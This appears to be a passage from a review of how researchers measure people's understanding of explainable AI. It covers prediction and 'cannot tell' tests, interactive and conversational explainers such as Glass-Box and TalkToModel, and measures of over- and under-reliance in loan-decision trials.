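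For a system that chooses among many actions, nearly every prediction may be wrong by a strict count. Koujalgi and colleagues proposed a measure called Loss in Value in 2024 to show how wrong each prediction is:

loss = agent's value for its own action − agent's value for the predicted action

Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, in *Loss in Value*, applied this measure to a program that played a larger version of noughts and crosses. The value of a move was the program's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing, in percentage points. If the program chooses a move worth 40, a user who predicted a move worth 38 loses 2 points, and one who predicted a move worth −30 loses 70. A strict count would mark both predictions wrong. A user who predicts a different but equally good move loses nothing.

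The study had 69 participants, who made 17 predictions over three games. Half saw the program's original explanations, and the rest saw a revised version that included the program's five best options for its previous move. Right-or-wrong scoring showed a visible difference between the groups on only one prediction, while Loss in Value showed differences on six. On three of those six, the game continued much as before, and choosing one of the five listed moves worked well. On the other three, the game had changed direction, and people with the revised version were significantly more likely to pick one of the outdated moves.

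This finding gives the designers something specific to fix, which neither group's average would have revealed. But Hamid and colleagues identified the six predictions by looking at charts, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The measure also scores predictions against the program's own estimates. If the program wrongly rates two moves as equal, a user who confuses them isn't penalized. This is appropriate for testing knowledge of the program but not of the game.

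### Following a mental model over time

A single test doesn't show when or why users changed their minds. Block and Ragan propose collecting micro-entries, short notes that users write while they work. The software repeatedly prompts users to describe what pattern they have noticed and how they would explain it. It timestamps each note and keeps earlier versions when users revise one, so researchers can connect a change of mind with what was on the screen.

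Their invented example follows a user, Shelly, as she explores an image classifier's "tench" category. After 14 minutes, she asks whether tench are people or fish, because the classifier responds to fingers and faces. A minute later, she decides they are fish. After 20 minutes, she notes that the classifier uses people and fingers to recognise tench, perhaps because the pictures show anglers holding up their catch. An interview at the end might have captured only this last idea.

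Writing notes may change the understanding that the notes are meant to measure. Block and Ragan warn that prompts can interrupt people's thinking and make them invent reasons they did not have before. Writing notes may also improve people's understanding, either by making them reflect or by freeing their memory. A study of how ordinary users learn therefore needs a comparison group that writes no notes.

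In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainability on the Users’ Mental Models of Robots*, Gebellí, Ros and colleagues suggest tracking completeness and correctness separately over time. Of the credit rule's four statements, user A knows only the two that don't concern extra or missing accounts, so A's model is 50% complete and 100% correct. User B has a belief about all four and is wrong only about accounts above three, so B's model is 100% complete and 75% correct. Both users wrongly expect the refused applicant to be approved, but the separate scores show that A needs new information and B needs a correction. Researchers have to decide in advance how to code views like A's belief that accounts don't matter, because it could count as a false belief instead of missing knowledge.

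Gebellí and colleagues would also ask users what they think they know. Perceived completeness is the share of questions that users say they can answer, and perceived correctness is their average rating of how well they understand the subjects of those questions. The researchers recommend measuring at least before people start using the system, when they stop, and before and after any long break. They expect users to overestimate their knowledge at first and become more realistic over time, but have not yet tested this with users.

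### Testing whether users know an explanation's limits

A user can read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people for both. Participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted disease risk. For each kind, they read one statement about something the explanation showed and one about something it left out, and judged whether each was true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation.

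| Explanation | Correct about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Map of predictions as two inputs vary | 85% |
| Feature importance for the whole model | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model's full structure | 50% |

People did worse on what the explanations left out. They did best with counterfactuals, but only 39% recognised that the explanation didn't support the statement, compared with 33% for random answers. They were significantly less likely to recognise this with the other three kinds of explanation. Many took the two inputs on the map to be the most important, although the researchers had chosen them at random from the inputs the model used.

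Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also more misleading. The comparison with counterfactuals supports this, but the explanation showing the model's full structure does not fit the pattern well. People understood it least, yet they did not recognise its limits significantly better than those of the two easiest explanations. The statements also differed for each kind of explanation, so some of the differences may come from the wording.

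People who were right about what an explanation showed were more confident than those who were wrong. But people who drew conclusions the explanation didn't support were also more confident than those who recognized its limits, and this difference was significant for feature importance and the model's full structure. Adding a confidence rating to a test therefore won't reliably identify people who read too much into an explanation.

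*Explanation Navigator* applied the method to credit decisions in 2026. Each participant answered ten questions, all with the option "cannot tell from this explanation". That option was correct for the six questions about something the participant's explanation did not show. Xuan and colleagues found that participants given only an explanation and a short note about it recognised these gaps 28.7% of the time for feature importance and 16.4% for ICE curves. With feature importance, they answered 67.6% of the other four questions correctly.

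The two kinds of question need separate scores. A participant who chose "cannot tell" every time would get 60% overall, more than the average participant in either group, without understanding anything. In the earlier study, people chose "cannot infer" too rarely, fewer than two times out of eight on average, although it was right four times. Some may have known that the information was missing but felt that a test ought to have a definite answer, so clear instructions and a practice question would help.

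### Why measures disagree

Two sound tests can give opposite results for Applicant E. If a researcher asks what a seventh account would do to the refused applicant's score, E correctly says it would fall and passes the prediction task. But the −15 on the chart does not show this, because having too few accounts can produce the same figure. E would be wrong on a "cannot tell" question about the same chart. The results differ because the "cannot tell" question tests whether the explanation justifies E's belief about the system, and the prediction task tests only the belief itself.

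People can also do a task well without being able to describe how the system works, or describe it well but do the task badly. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict it better, and another in which people controlled a simulated factory well with limited or mistaken understanding. How well people feel they understand a system can also differ from how well they describe it or do the task. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, one group did better than the other on the final test but did not rate its own understanding higher.

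For this reason, it is better to choose measures that fit a particular claim than to average them into one score. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) uses three measures. Participants first predict the system's decisions, then rate the relevance of each input, such as a parchment's colour or word count, and finally complete the satisfaction scale. Researchers can use the relevance ratings to identify people who predict the system's decisions well but attribute them to the wrong input, as the loan officer with the wrong rule might.

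| Claim about users | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| They can predict the system | Predictions on new cases that separate the likely mistakes, including cases where the system is wrong |
| The explanation improved their predictions | The same kind of test before and after, with a comparison group that studies the examples without explanations |
| They know how the system works | Teach-back, a diagram or chosen rules, compared with the real system, plus predictions on unfamiliar cases |
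| They know what the explanation leaves out | "Cannot tell" questions, scored separately from questions that the explanation answers |
| They know how well they understand | Their own ratings before the test, compared with their results |
| Their understanding lasts | Repeated tests, including after a break or an update |

Few projects can do all of this for every participant. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests eliciting full mental models from a representative group of 10 to 12 people. If the quality of their mental models correlates with their performance, later studies can measure performance alone. With so few people, only a strong correlation would be convincing, and researchers would need to recheck it whenever the system, the explanations or the users change substantially.

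## Letting users choose and adjust explanations

Testing people between explanations takes time, and software that estimates their beliefs is sometimes wrong. A designer can avoid relying on either by making the explanation interactive, meaning that users can influence it after they first see it.

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviews 48 studies of interactive explanations and sorts the techniques into three groups. Selective techniques let users pick what to see, for example by opening a tab on a dashboard. Mutable techniques let them change something and get a new result. Dialogic techniques let them talk with the system.

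Mutable techniques let users change either an input or a setting of the explanation, and the two changes teach different things. The refused credit applicant might change the number of accounts to see how the score responds. Or the applicant might ask only for counterfactuals that leave the number of accounts unchanged, which gives another answer about the same case.

Bertrand and colleagues found that users considered interactive explanations more useful, and that these explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI but took longer. The evidence on mental effort and overconfidence was contradictory.

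### The case for interaction and the Glass-Box demonstration

Sokol and Flach argue that explanations should be interactive because people normally understand things by questioning one another. Users who can steer an explanation can also use it for their own purposes, such as checking whether a decision was fair.

They distinguish an interactive explanation from an interactive interface. If users can zoom into a chart or swap it for another but can't change what the explanation contains, only the interface is interactive. For example, some methods explain an image classifier by dividing a picture into patches and showing how much each patch contributed to the classification. The patches often cut across meaningful parts, such as a dog's ear. In an interactive explanation, the user could first merge the patches that make up the ear and then see how much the ear contributed.

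Sokol and Flach built Glass-Box, which answered spoken or typed questions about a credit decision. It used a decision tree trained on German credit data. The table applies its main types of question to the refused applicant, who has a 3-year payment record and six accounts.

| Question | Type of answer | Answer for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | A counterfactual with as few changes as possible | Close three accounts |
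| Why, despite my accounts? | A counterfactual that leaves accounts unchanged | Pay on time for another three years and three months |
| Why, given my accounts and payment record? | A counterfactual that changes both | Close two accounts and pay on time for another nine months |
| What if I closed all six accounts? | The decision for the altered case | Still refused |

Asking the last question would have saved the applicant from closing every account. Users who kept asking "why?" got further counterfactuals until none were left. Users could also ask whether the decision was fair, and Glass-Box would look for a counterfactual that changed a legally protected characteristic.

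Sokol and Flach collected informal feedback from six AI experts at a conference and 11 visitors to a research festival. Many were satisfied with the answers and said that the adjusted explanations gave them information they wanted, unlike the default one. Some found the voice slow and clunky. The most common worry was that they couldn't argue with the system or convince it that a decision was wrong. All of them had shown an interest in trying the device, and nobody tested their understanding, so the demonstration shows only that some people like steering explanations.

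It also revealed two risks. People tended to apply an explanation of one case to similar cases, where it might not hold. And each counterfactual disclosed an exact threshold in the decision tree, so someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct the model or learn to game it. A lender could limit the number of questions or replace exact figures with phrases such as "slightly older", but vague advice is harder to follow.

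### Separating interaction from extra content

Suppose a lender gives one group of applicants the feature-importance chart and another group a tool for changing the inputs. If the second group does better on a test, it may be because the tool lets people discover that the score peaks at three accounts, which the chart doesn't show. Adding an ICE curve to the chart might have worked just as well, without any interaction.

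A fair comparison therefore needs informational parity, meaning that every group can get the same information about the system. Extra content can help. Bove and colleagues found in 2023 that people who explored several counterfactuals for a loan decision understood it better than people who saw only one.

Interaction could also help in ways unrelated to an explanation's content. Choosing what to try may lead people to test a guess instead of just reading. They can go at their own pace and focus on whatever they don't yet understand. But interaction could do harm, because controls take effort to learn and people may explore the wrong things.

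*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shows how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. In its experiment, 199 people were asked to learn how an algorithm sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The algorithm used 15 facts about each applicant. In the interactive versions, people could change any of these facts and see the resulting decision. In the static versions, they browsed a fixed set of applicants. One version of each type also had a bar chart showing how much each fact contributed to the decision. A comparison group saw only a list of the facts.

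Everyone answered 12 questions about the algorithm. Three were about facts whose names the researchers had hidden, so that people couldn't rely on their own ideas about admissions. The averages below follow from the published regression results.

| Version | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Static, no bar chart | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Static, with bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
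| Interactive, no bar chart | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Interactive, with bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

People with an interactive version gave 1.5 to 1.8 more correct answers than people with the matching static version, and took a little over four minutes longer. Cheng and colleagues report larger differences, of 2.06 answers and 4.75 minutes, apparently because their calculation grouped the list-only participants with those given a static version. They found no sign that the benefit depended on people's education or technical knowledge. None of the versions affected trust in the algorithm, and some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such decisions.

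The groups did not have equal information, though. Someone who changes one fact and keeps the other 14 fixed can see exactly what that fact does, which is much harder to work out from applicants who differ in many ways at once. People who could browse 20 applicants in the static version without a bar chart did not do significantly better than people who saw only the list. According to the paper, people also used the interfaces to answer the questions, so some may have looked up answers instead of remembering them.

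The experiment gives designers a good reason to offer a tool for changing inputs instead of a gallery of examples. It doesn't show that people learned more because they made the changes themselves. A recorded demonstration of the same changes might have taught them as much.

### Control over counterfactuals

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tried to hold the information constant. In a laboratory in Karlsruhe, 64 students of technical subjects spent 30 minutes studying an artificial classifier. Its inputs were labelled only with the letters A to E, and just three affected the outcome. Participants could choose from ten cases and request sets of ten counterfactuals as often as they liked.

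Each input had a slider that set how readily the counterfactuals would change it, and the lowest position ruled out any change. One group had fixed settings, the software chose new settings at random for another group's every request, and the third group moved the sliders themselves.

| Average | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened plus counterfactual sets requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
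| Seconds spent per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Own rating of understanding (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Explanation satisfaction (1–7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People who controlled the settings with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but the three groups did not differ significantly in objective understanding or satisfaction. The researchers had expected random settings to work best on both measures.

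Mental demand was significantly higher with random settings than with fixed ones, even though the random group had no controls to operate. Varied explanations therefore seem to take more effort to use, which helps to explain the extra workload. Frustration was highest among the people who had to set the sliders.

People with sliders also ruled out inputs 33% of the time, compared with 14% for the random settings. Kölmel and colleagues think they were trying to simplify the task. Ruling out an input can also be a good experiment, because it shows whether the outcome can change without it. The averages don't show who was simplifying the task and who was experimenting.

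With only about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. A rough calculation from the published averages and their spread suggests that the effect of control on understanding, compared with fixed settings, could have been anywhere from a loss of 1.2 points out of ten to a gain of 0.6. Cheng and colleagues found a benefit of 13% to 15% of the questions, and one that large therefore looks unlikely in this task. However, the task was fairly easy, and average scores above seven left limited room for improvement.

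The two experiments don't contradict each other. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment could invent an applicant, guess the decision and check their guess. Participants in the Karlsruhe experiment could change how the software searched for counterfactuals, but they couldn't enter a case of their own. The Karlsruhe result is therefore stronger evidence against adding settings to an explanation than against letting people try out inputs.

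The two groups also had unequal options, since people with fixed settings couldn't ask for counterfactuals that left a particular input unchanged. This should have favoured the people with sliders, so their failure to do better is stronger evidence against a benefit from the sliders. A stricter design would show each person in one group the exact sequence of explanations that someone in the other group had chosen, so that both saw the same content but only one had chosen it.

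Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people with fixed settings rated their understanding highest because of the illusion of explanatory depth. But an application with sliders also has more to understand. Participants rated the statement "I understand how the application's algorithm works", so a simpler possibility is that those who had struggled with the sliders were accurately rating their understanding of the sliders.

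### Opening details on demand

Picking what to read is easier than adjusting settings. Progressive disclosure lets users pick by revealing further detail when they ask for it. According to UX Tigers, the website of usability expert Jakob Nielsen, this design keeps everything in a fixed place and changes only how much is shown. By contrast, users can't learn where things are in menus that rearrange themselves according to recent use.

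Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested progressive disclosure with 32 people. Their explanations described the data used to train an AI system, including how it was collected and what it contained. They tested a summary and a detailed version, each with and without progressive disclosure. Within each version, the two presentations contained nearly the same information.

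People preferred the detailed version. It increased their trust and sense of understanding but took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce this effort, although people felt they had learned more with it. The researchers' follow-up paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), adds that progressive disclosure had no meaningful effect on trust or perceived understanding. It also reports that the average effort for the detailed version was only 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so there may have been little effort to reduce.

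It is unclear whether people understood more. Anik and Bunt asked participants to criticise the AI system and checked the accuracy of their criticisms, but participants drew different and equally defensible conclusions from the same information. Anik and Bunt call this a limited measure of understanding. They also noticed that participants read some parts of the detailed explanations and skipped others, which could leave a reader confident but only partly informed.

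An earlier study gives more direct evidence that people can choose badly. Anik and Bunt (2024), in *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 39 people information about the data behind an automated hiring system, either as a continuous narrative or as questions whose answers they could open. Anik's summary, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, reports that people with the question-and-answer format felt more in control and made more specific criticisms, but investigated only what they already suspected and missed problems they didn't know to ask about.

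This is a reason for lenders to put the most important facts, such as the penalty for having too few accounts, where every applicant will see them.

### Adding detail in steps

A designer can also break up a complex explanation without asking users to choose anything. In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) explained an AI system's house price estimates with a basic rule for typical houses and additions for unusual ones. They took inspiration from teaching, where physics students, for example, learn Newton's mechanics first and only later learn how relativity changes it at very high speeds.

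In their example, each thousand square feet of living area adds $95,000 to the price of a house smaller than 2,500 square feet. For larger houses, the rate is $120,000 higher, or $215,000. The explanation calculates the price as:

estimated price = sum of (basic rate + addition) × input value, plus a fixed adjustment

The inputs are the number of bathrooms, living area, quality grade and age. The additions apply only to larger houses, and the fixed adjustment can also change for those houses. The software that fits the rule penalizes every addition that isn't zero, so it keeps the additions few and small. This gives people less to remember but makes the rule somewhat less accurate.

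Bo and colleagues compared this with three other kinds of explanation: one rule for all houses, two separate rules for smaller and larger houses, and a different rule for each house based on similar ones. The first column of figures below shows the average gap between each explanation's estimates and the AI's prices, and the second shows how many numbers a person would have to learn.

| Explanation | Average gap from the AI's price | Numbers to learn |
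|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | $68,000 | 5 |
| Basic rule plus additions | $54,000 | Up to 10 |
| Two separate rules | $49,000 | 10 |
| A rule for each house | $32,000 | 5 for every house |

In the main experiment, 160 people predicted the AI's prices for 30 houses. For each house, they made one estimate without an explanation and another with one, then saw the AI's answer. The first estimates of people who had learned the single rule were off by $270,000 on average, compared with about $173,000 for the other three groups. Much of this difference probably comes from the content of the explanations, because a single rule can't show that the AI uses different rates for larger houses.

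The fairest test of adding detail in steps is to compare it with two separate rules, because both explanations split the houses at the same size and approximate the AI about equally well. People predicted the AI's prices about equally well with either, but those who learned the basic rule plus additions were faster. They took about as long as people with the single rule, and these two groups together averaged 47 seconds per estimate, compared with 56 seconds for the other two groups.

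The evidence that the method helps people remember is weaker. People who used it recalled the fixed adjustment better than people who had seen the single rule or a rule for each house, but not significantly better than people with two separate rules. For most of the other numbers, recall did not differ significantly between the four groups. Everyone took the memory test in the same session, so it is unclear how much they would have remembered a week later.

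Participants saw a random selection of smaller and larger houses, so the experiment did not test teaching the basic rule first, as a physics teacher would. The results may also not extend to people less comfortable with arithmetic, because applicants had to show before the experiment that they could use the rates correctly, and 336 failed while 160 passed.

### Whether people explore what they misunderstand

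The strongest argument for letting users steer explanations is that they can focus on gaps in their own understanding, but none of these experiments measured whether they do. A researcher could test this by giving people a prediction task and then recording what they explore. For example, if someone's predictions showed that they thought the number of accounts didn't affect the credit score, the researcher could check whether they ever tried changing that number.

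## Conversational explainers: how they work and what trials have found

Tabs, sliders and expandable notes require users to find the right control. A conversational explainer answers users' questions about an AI model turn by turn, so the refused applicant could just ask what would happen with a seventh account.

### The case for dialogue

Tim Miller's review of social science research, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), supports Sokol and Flach's view that people explain things through conversation. Miller concluded that explainers fit what they say to what they think the other person believes. He drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which are to say what is true, say as much as the listener needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear.

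Miller describes two experiments that support this view. In one, Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a school fight. Participants then explained George's behaviour to someone who knew about George, about the fight, or about neither. They tended to choose causes that the listener didn't know.

In the other, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from his weekly hours of study. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when participants knew the facts had been chosen at random, so people seem to assume that whatever they are told is relevant. If only two inputs to a score matter, a lender who lists them all may weaken the effect of those two.

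Miller points out that the questions and answers don't have to be verbal. Clicking on part of a chart can be a question, and a new chart can be the answer. His argument supports letting people ask questions, but it doesn't show that typing into a chat window is better than clicking.

Still, people who work with explanations want to be able to converse with them. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used feature importance in their work. Twenty-four of the 26 brought up interactive dialogue before the interviewers did, and 25 disliked being unable to converse with current explanations. Seventeen wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them. This is understandable, since only 11 knew the technical details of LIME, a common feature-importance method, and nobody knew those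 of any other method.

These experienced users were describing a tool they hoped for, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence on whether dialogue would help a loan applicant understand a score. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) gives a more recent reason to find out: many people now meet AI mainly through conversation, yet researchers still mostly treat an explanation as an object to show to users.

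### From a question to an answer

A conversational explainer has to work out what the user wants to know, run a method that can supply the answer, and put the result into words. Suppose the refused applicant, who has six accounts, asks, "What if I open another account?"

1. The system matches the question to an information need, here "what if", and fills in the details: this applicant, with seven accounts.
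2. It runs the lender's model on the altered case, which gives 50 − 8 − 20 = 22.
3. It replies that the score would fall from 27 to 22 and that the lender would still refuse.

The first job is the hardest, particularly with follow-up questions. If the applicant next asks, "And if I close three?", the system has to work out whether they mean three of the six real accounts or three of the seven imagined ones. Closing three of six leaves three, for a score of 42 and an approval. Closing three of seven leaves four, for a score of 37 and a refusal. If the system chooses the wrong starting number, its calculation will be correct but won't answer the applicant's question.

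Designers have three main ways of doing the first job.

| | How the system identifies the question | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | The user picks it from a list | The system can't misread it | Users can't ask anything else |
| Parser | A trained model translates it into a command | Users can choose their own words | Each new dataset needs its own training examples |
| Language model with tools | A general model chooses a function from a list of descriptions | Users can choose their own words, and no special training is necessary | The model may misread the question or invent missing details |

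The best-known parser is in TalkToModel, a system for models that use tabular data, described in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022). The parser turns each question into a command in a small programming language. For the applicant's first question, the command would select the applicant's record, add one to the number of accounts and run the prediction. Other operations look up the previous selection or request so that the system can interpret follow-up questions.

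To train the parser, the software fills the gaps in prewritten questions with names and values from a dataset, which typically produces 20,000 to 40,000 examples. When the parser writes a command, the software blocks any word that would break the command language's grammar, so every command runs, though it may be the wrong one. In tests on reworded questions, the best version produced exactly the right command 77% of the time for diabetes data, 66% for data on reoffending and 64% for credit data. On commands whose structure was missing from its training examples, it was right 24% to 51% of the time.

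TalkToModel also chooses between explanation methods. If a user asks which inputs matter most, it runs several feature-importance methods and slightly changes the inputs that each one ranks highest. It then shows the result from the method whose top inputs, when changed, affect the prediction most. Users don't have to choose a method, as Lakkaraju and colleagues' interviewees wanted, but they also don't see how much the methods disagreed.

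Newer systems give the first job to a general language model. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) sends the model the user's question, the conversation so far and a description of each available function. The model returns the function to run and its inputs. The best of four models chose correctly for 93% to 94% of 100 test questions about energy use. Krjutškov and colleagues compare this with TalkToModel's 77%, but the two tests used different questions and data, and Explainability Assistant's language models were several years newer.

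Accuracy also depends on how awkward the questions are. Barbu and colleagues tested six models on 343 requests about heart patients, including vague, contradictory and impossible ones. The best model handled 90% correctly and the worst 72%. When a request conflicted with the conversation so far, accuracy ranged from 13% to 87%. When the user didn't say which patient they meant, some models silently chose patient 0 or patient 1, which would give the user a correct explanation of the wrong patient's prediction.

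Lakkaraju and colleagues foresaw a trade-off in the last job, putting the result into words. Scripted answers are reliable but take a lot of work to write and can be too rigid for a long conversation, while free-form answers are flexible but may be false. TalkToModel and the system by Barbu and colleagues both use scripted templates. In the latter, the language model never receives the results, so it can't misreport them or pass patients' data to an outside company. It still writes a sentence about what it is going to do, so users can notice if it has misread their request.

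### Finding answers with TalkToModel

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular explanation dashboard. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level knowledge of it. Everyone answered five questions about a diabetes model with each tool, in random order. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the model's prediction for a certain patient. Participants could answer that they couldn't tell.

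| Health workers | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 75% | 86% |
| Share of those answers that were correct | 66% | 92% |
| Correct answers as a share of all questions | 49% | 79% |

The 13 specialists did even better with TalkToModel, and every answer they gave was correct. Across both groups, the median time per question fell from 159 seconds to 76.

Almost half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important inputs for an individual. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, select the right person, switch to individual explanations and rank the inputs. TalkToModel did all this in response to a one-sentence request from the user.

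Participants had the tools open while they answered, so the trial shows that dialogue helped people look things up, but not that they could have predicted what the model would do after closing the chat. Looking things up may be enough for a doctor who needs one fact about one patient, but an applicant who has to plan the next few years needs to remember how the score works.

Slack and colleagues report that the conversational part of the system could not handle only six of more than 1,000 questions and requests. That is far fewer failures than the parser's accuracy in their own tests would suggest. The trial's questions may have been simpler than the test questions, and the count may also leave out questions that the system misread but still answered.

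### A list of questions against a full report

The income-prediction study in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* tested what people could predict without help. It recruited 200 people online and analysed results from 107, excluding those who didn't finish, rushed or failed attention checks.

Participants took the same prediction test, without explanations, before and after a learning phase. In that phase, they made a prediction for each case, saw the model's output and explanations of it, and then tried a slightly altered version of the case.

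The two groups differed only in how they got the explanations. The 54 people in the static group saw a report with every explanation at once. The other 53 had a list of questions beside a chat window and clicked the ones they wanted to ask. They could ask which inputs mattered most or least, how strongly each one counted, what would switch the prediction, how much could change without switching it, what would happen if one input changed, and how common different values were. The researchers didn't let people type their own questions because the system might misread them and they would have had to train a parser.

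People who chose their own questions predicted the model better in the final test than people in the static group (p = 0.004). The published statistics imply that a randomly chosen person from the first group would outscore one from the static group about 65% of the time. They also suggest that the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts a difference in only one direction. The result would still be significant in a two-sided test (p ≈ 0.008).

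The question group did better only when participants had to work without the explanations. During the learning phase, they did not do significantly better on the altered cases. They also did not rate their understanding higher, and they were no more confident in their final predictions.

The static group had access to all the same explanations, so extra content can't explain the difference. The full report may have overwhelmed people, or diluted the important facts as in the study of students' grades. Choosing a question may also have made people think about what they didn't know. The trial can't separate these possibilities. A report with sections that people could open one at a time might have worked just as well, because clicking a listed question is much like opening a section.

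Another reason for caution is that the researchers removed almost half of the participants after the groups had begun using different formats. If one format made more people give up or rush, the remaining participants may not have been comparable across groups.

### What the best learners asked

The researchers also compared the 15 people in the question group who improved most with 15 who improved least or got worse. Those who improved most asked more questions. They were especially likely to ask what would happen if one input changed and everything else stayed the same, which an ICE curve shows. Their next most frequent question was which inputs mattered most.

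People who improved a lot also typically started with the most important inputs and then explored them one by one. Those who improved little were more likely to go straight to a single input, ask a few questions and move on. For the refused applicant, the better order would be to find out that the number of accounts mattered most and then try different numbers.

The questions may not have caused the improvement, because motivated people may both ask more and learn more. Users' preferences may also be a poor guide to designing explanations. Both the best and the worst learners rated the question about changing one input as the least useful, although the best learners relied on it most.

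### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Users who have to decide whether to follow an AI's advice need to do more than predict its output. They can over-rely on the AI by following wrong advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting right advice. To measure both, researchers ask people to decide once on their own and again after seeing the AI's advice. They then look at the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right.

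- relative AI reliance = times the person switched to correct advice ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct
- relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct decision ÷ times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Suppose participant G judges ten loan applications and the advice is right for seven. G's initial decision is wrong on four of those seven, and G switches to the advice on three of the four, so relative AI reliance is 3/4 = 0.75. On the three applications with wrong advice, G is initially right on two and keeps one of those decisions, so relative self-reliance is 1/2 = 0.5. G ends up with seven correct decisions.

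Participant H starts with the same ten decisions but follows the AI every time. H also gets seven right, with a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0. Accuracy alone would not show that H never caught an AI mistake.

The measures leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, even when both were wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, adds that little research has yet examined how valid they are in different fields.

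### Loan decisions with five kinds of support

He and colleagues used these measures in the largest of the trials described here, with 306 people. Each participant judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also consult the same five explanation methods in one of four forms:

- a dashboard with tabs
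- a menu dialogue, in which participants clicked on questions
- a steered menu dialogue, which also suggested checking the three inputs that participants had said mattered most to their own decision
- a chat with a language model (GPT-4), which took typed questions, ran the methods and wrote the answers

Participants had to look at two or more explanations in each conversation.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding of the AI system did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two menu dialogues, and He and colleagues write that they found no support for their hypothesis. The tests therefore don't support the claim in their abstract that the conversational interface can give users a better understanding of the system than a dashboard. Trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the dialogues either.

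The language model did worse on an objective measure. Participants named the three inputs that had most influenced their decision, and the researchers compared these with the model's ranking, using a score that gives partial credit for near misses. Answers from people who had chatted with the language model matched the ranking significantly less well than answers from people who had used the dashboard or either menu dialogue.

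But this is an odd test of understanding. Someone who knows the AI gives most weight to credit history but thinks it should look at income instead would name income and lose points. The results for the language-model group are also more exploratory than the rest, because He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up to their preregistered plan.

The results for reliance are clearer.

| Average | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu dialogue | Steered menu dialogue | Language model |
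|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Without explanations, people kept 57% of their correct decisions when the AI disagreed. The figure was 29% with a dashboard, 23% with the menu dialogue and 11% with the language model. All four groups with explanations did significantly worse than the group without. The language-model group also did significantly worse than the dashboard group, but the menu-dialogue groups did not. Most of the harm therefore came with explanations of any kind, and the language model seems to have added to it.

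Explanations also made people somewhat more willing to accept correct advice, although the increase over advice alone was significant only for the plain menu dialogue. The gains roughly offset the losses, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, even though people with the language model spent nearly three times as long as those with advice alone.

He and colleagues think the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, and that fluent conversation made it stronger. People who felt they understood more did rely on the AI more, but the trial did not measure the illusion directly. Participants may instead have taken any explanation as a sign that the system was competent.

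Accepting all of the AI's advice was also a defensible policy, since it would have got 70% of cases right, more than the average in any group. But someone doing this would never rescue an applicant whom the AI had wrongly refused, which is partly why banks usually keep a loan officer in the process. Each participant saw wrong advice only about three times, so the self-reliance figures are informative about groups but much less so about individuals.

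Other research suggests that explanations often persuade people without helping them judge when the AI is wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature importance alone, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in ordinary language, without dialogue. They increased appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but people corrected wrong advice no more often with them (38%) than without (40%). If an AI is usually right, an explanation can improve people's results just by making them follow its advice more often.

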